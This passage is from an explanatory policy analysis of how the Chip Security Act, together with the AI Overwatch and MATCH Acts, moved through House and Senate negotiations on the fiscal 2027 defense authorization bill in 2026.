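
No one has publicly explained the omission. An objection from the committee with authority over export controls was a plausible explanation in 2025 but looks much weaker in 2026. It cannot explain the omission of AI Overwatch, at least, because the committee's chairman asked for its inclusion. Either House leaders did not want the fight, perhaps because of the White House, or the sponsors had already decided that the Senate was a better place to have it. The news from the Senate two weeks later fits the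 second explanation but does not rule out the first.

On 22 July the House passed H.R. 8800 by four votes. The bill had won 44 of 56 votes in committee but had become a party-line measure, largely because Republicans had attached the SAVE America Act on voter eligibility. In *Scott Votes Against Partisan Defense Bill* (Office of Congressman Bobby Scott, 2026), the Virginia Democrat praised the committee's version as strong and explained why he had opposed the version the House passed. House Republicans (2026) quoted Mike Rogers, the Armed Services chairman, calling the bill a boost to Trump's "Peace Through Strength" agenda. The chip act was outside this dispute, but that did not help it, because the negotiators now had no House provision to work from.

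### The Senate package

On Tuesday 14 July, Jim Banks announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) that he had "secured the inclusion" of AI Overwatch in the defense bill. A more exact news report, *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (reposted by Office of Senator Jim Banks the next day, 2026), cited several sources as saying that the manager's amendment, the leaders' negotiated package, would include AI Overwatch, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment.

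That was an important gain, because a place in this package normally means senior senators from both parties will accept a measure. But it was still only a plan to amend a bill, and on the day Banks made his announcement, Democrats voted against beginning debate on that bill, S. 4784, citing the Iran war and the bill's cost. Senators had meanwhile filed many individual amendments, which were ordered to lie on the table, according to the Congressional Record for 13 July.

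The full Senate had still not passed its bill three months later. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' proposals in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, using the House-passed version and the Senate committee's version. There is no sign that the Senate passed its bill afterward. Later accounts that describe the chip measures as part of the bill since July rely on too literal a reading of Banks's announcement.

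| Version | Date | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8800 from House Armed Services | 4 June | Apparently not included |
| S. 4784 from Senate Armed Services | Reported 15 June | Apparently not included |
| Huizenga's House amendment | 28 June | Whole text, as an unnumbered section of title XVII |
| H.R. 8800 as the House passed it | 22 July | Apparently not included |
| Senate manager's amendment | Mid-July | Reportedly included; press accounts give no amendment or section number |
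| Negotiated final text | Not public on 5 December | Reportedly to be included |

### AI Overwatch and MATCH

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others of that class to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months (two years in an earlier version). Weaker chips such as the H200, one generation older, would need a license for each sale. Commerce would first have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply or help unauthorized users reach chips remotely. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale, according to Faisal. Lawfare compares this review to the one Congress has over arms sales. If the review works the same way, the president could veto a resolution blocking a chip sale. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with such a resolution. Faisal also describes a provision, backed by Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania,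 against Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

The MATCH Act would restrict the chipmaking equipment that ASML, a Dutch company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one, can sell to China or service there. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line. According to Faisal, negotiators softened the servicing provision so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than being banned outright. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year.

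### What the Chip Security Act gains and risks in this company

The bills work better together. A ban on selling Blackwells to China would make smuggled ones more valuable there, so the government would have more need to know where exported chips went. Huizenga's June text lets Commerce waive location checks if, among other things, enough foreign chips are on the market. MATCH is meant to keep Chinese factories from making such chips, and the more trouble Huawei has producing competitive ones, the harder it would be for a future Secretary to justify the waiver.

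Packaging the three bills together also helps the Chip Security Act politically. Banks and Mast back AI Overwatch, which best addressed public anger at Nvidia after the Megaspeed reports. The Chip Security Act covers a more technical subject, chip location, and had spent 19 months in Scott's committee without a markup. As part of the package, it only had to avoid objections.

Opposition to AI Overwatch and MATCH could also defeat the Chip Security Act, because negotiators might drop the whole package to satisfy opponents of either bill. The White House's AI adviser criticized AI Overwatch, according to Lawfare, although the administration had itself recommended location verification. MATCH adds the Dutch and Japanese governments and their largest equipment makers as opponents, though they do not object to tracking Nvidia's servers.

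The three measures are separate provisions, and the Chip Security Act could become law without the others. A negotiator looking for a compromise might well cut the sales ban and keep the location checks, which would let both sides say that Congress had acted on smuggling. On balance, being grouped with the other two measures has probably helped the act, because it was the least controversial of the three and would be the easiest to save.

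### The autumn campaign

Opponents focused on the administration. By late September, Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying it to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026). They had reason to think this might work, because White House opposition had helped remove Banks's earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, in 2025. The White House had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July and does not appear to have taken one since.

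Banks had prepared for this by presenting AI Overwatch as Trump's own policy. In his July announcement, he described the bill as extending the president's existing restrictions and putting into law a January 2026 rule on H200 sales. That makes it awkward for the White House to object. The description is also selective, because the same rule opened the way for H200 sales to China, and a statute would reduce the president's freedom to change the policy.

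Elizabeth Warren was more confrontational. She warned that corporate profit could override national security policy, Mills reports, and she pressed Trump to keep Jensen Huang out of the negotiations. According to a Political Wire headline on 3 December, Cotton, the Chip Security Act's Senate sponsor, was pushing for an investigation of Nvidia even if it implicated Trump.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cosponsored the act in June. A month later, his party voted against opening debate on the defense bill because of objections unrelated to the act. Support for the act therefore did not guarantee its passage, which depends on the larger bill passing.

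Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, made the plainest argument for leaving the measures out. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to pass a defense bill without unrelated additions and to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. The objection to unrelated additions is weak for export controls, because the statute that authorizes them also passed as part of a defense bill. The worry about harm is stronger against AI Overwatch, which would forbid sales, but even there the immediate loss looks limited. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would not forbid sales to honest buyers. Its cost to the industry would come from running the checks and from losing customers who did not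 want to be checked, and nobody has published a good estimate of either.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, also objected, telling Chow in July that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served no one's interest. That objection too applies mainly to the other two bills, because a check for illegal diversion would not interrupt any lawful supply of chips to China.

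On the other side, American Compass, a conservative think tank, publicized a letter asking negotiators to keep all three provisions in the final bill. It described them as "already reportedly contained" in the Senate package, a more careful phrase than Banks used.

### How negotiators settle an outside provision

The chairman and the senior minority member of each Armed Services Committee lead the talks on the final text. In 2026 they are Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate, and Rogers and Adam Smith in the House. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated 6 October, went to exactly these four.

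The Senate often runs out of time to pass its own bill before these talks begin. It never passed its own version of the fiscal 2023 or fiscal 2025 bill, so the four leaders negotiated from the Senate committee's text and whatever amendments senators had agreed on. The manager's amendment could therefore matter in 2026 even though the Senate never adopted it.

The four settle provisions on military subjects. For anything else, their staff consult the committees with authority over the subject, normally the chair and the senior minority member in each chamber. No rule enforces this custom, but the Armed Services leaders follow it because they want other chairs to respect their jurisdiction, and because an angry chair can make trouble for the whole bill. Disputes that the committees can't resolve go to the leaders of the two chambers, who have to secure the votes.

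A chairman who consents to a provision often sets conditions, such as changes to the text, and the public may learn of those changes only when the bill is released. In November 2025, for example, Mast agreed to a full repeal of sanctions on Syria in that year's defense bill on the condition that lawmakers changed some nonbinding language from the Senate, according to Semafor's *Congress prepares to release defense policy bill text* (2025).

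For the chip measures, the consents that mattered most were these:

| Committee | Chair | Senior minority member |
|---|---|---|
| House Foreign Affairs | Mast, who had argued for the Chip Security Act and leads the House version of AI Overwatch | Meeks, who joined Mast's chip amendment |
| Senate Banking | Scott, with no public position until 3 December | Warren, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act |

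Huizenga's June text would also require the Commerce Department to send its reports to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which might give that committee a claim to be consulted. No coverage mentions an objection from the committee.

### Scott's agreement

By December, Scott was the only one of these four who had not publicly signaled support, so his endorsement made news. If he had refused, the Armed Services leaders would have had to leave the measures out or overrule a committee chairman from the majority party on a matter within his committee's jurisdiction.

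The two available accounts of 3 December differ on whether the measures were already in the package. Political Wire quotes Politico as calling Scott's support "a significant endorsement" of measures that lawmakers wanted in the package, which does not establish whether they had been included. Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and that Scott's was the final approval needed. Faisal's account is secondhand, but it fits what the other three had already said and done. The Chip Security Act's inclusion therefore seems likely but not yet certain, because a measure can still be dropped in the last days, as the GAIN AI Act was a year earlier.

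Neither account gives the terms. Both companion bills changed on the way into the package, one in the length of its sales ban and the other in its servicing rules, so the Chip Security Act may have changed too. The best clue is Faisal's description of it as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The House texts of March and June 2026 include inventories as an alternative to pings, while the bill Cotton introduced does not mention them. The negotiators therefore probably worked from one of the House rewrites or something close to them. The final text may not include the requirement Warren wants, that every chip report its location.

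### What has to happen next

With no text public on 5 December, there have been no votes on the final package. These steps remain:

1. The negotiators publish the text, usually with a statement explaining what they kept and what they dropped. Until then, nobody can compare the chip section with the March substitute.
2. The House votes, either under the fast procedure, which would take 290 votes if every member took part, or by a simple majority under a new resolution setting the terms of debate.
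3. The Senate votes. Reaching 60 votes will take Democrats who opposed even starting debate in July, and they are unlikely to help if the bill still contains the SAVE America Act.
4. The president signs or vetoes the whole bill. He cannot strike out the chip provisions and sign the rest.

A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. If the fiscal 2027 defense bill reaches Trump after 22 December, that period will run past the end of the 119th Congress on 3 January, and he could kill the bill by leaving it unsigned. If it arrives sooner, Congress would have a chance to override a veto, as it did on 1 January 2021 with the fiscal 2021 defense bill, which Trump had vetoed on 23 December 2020.
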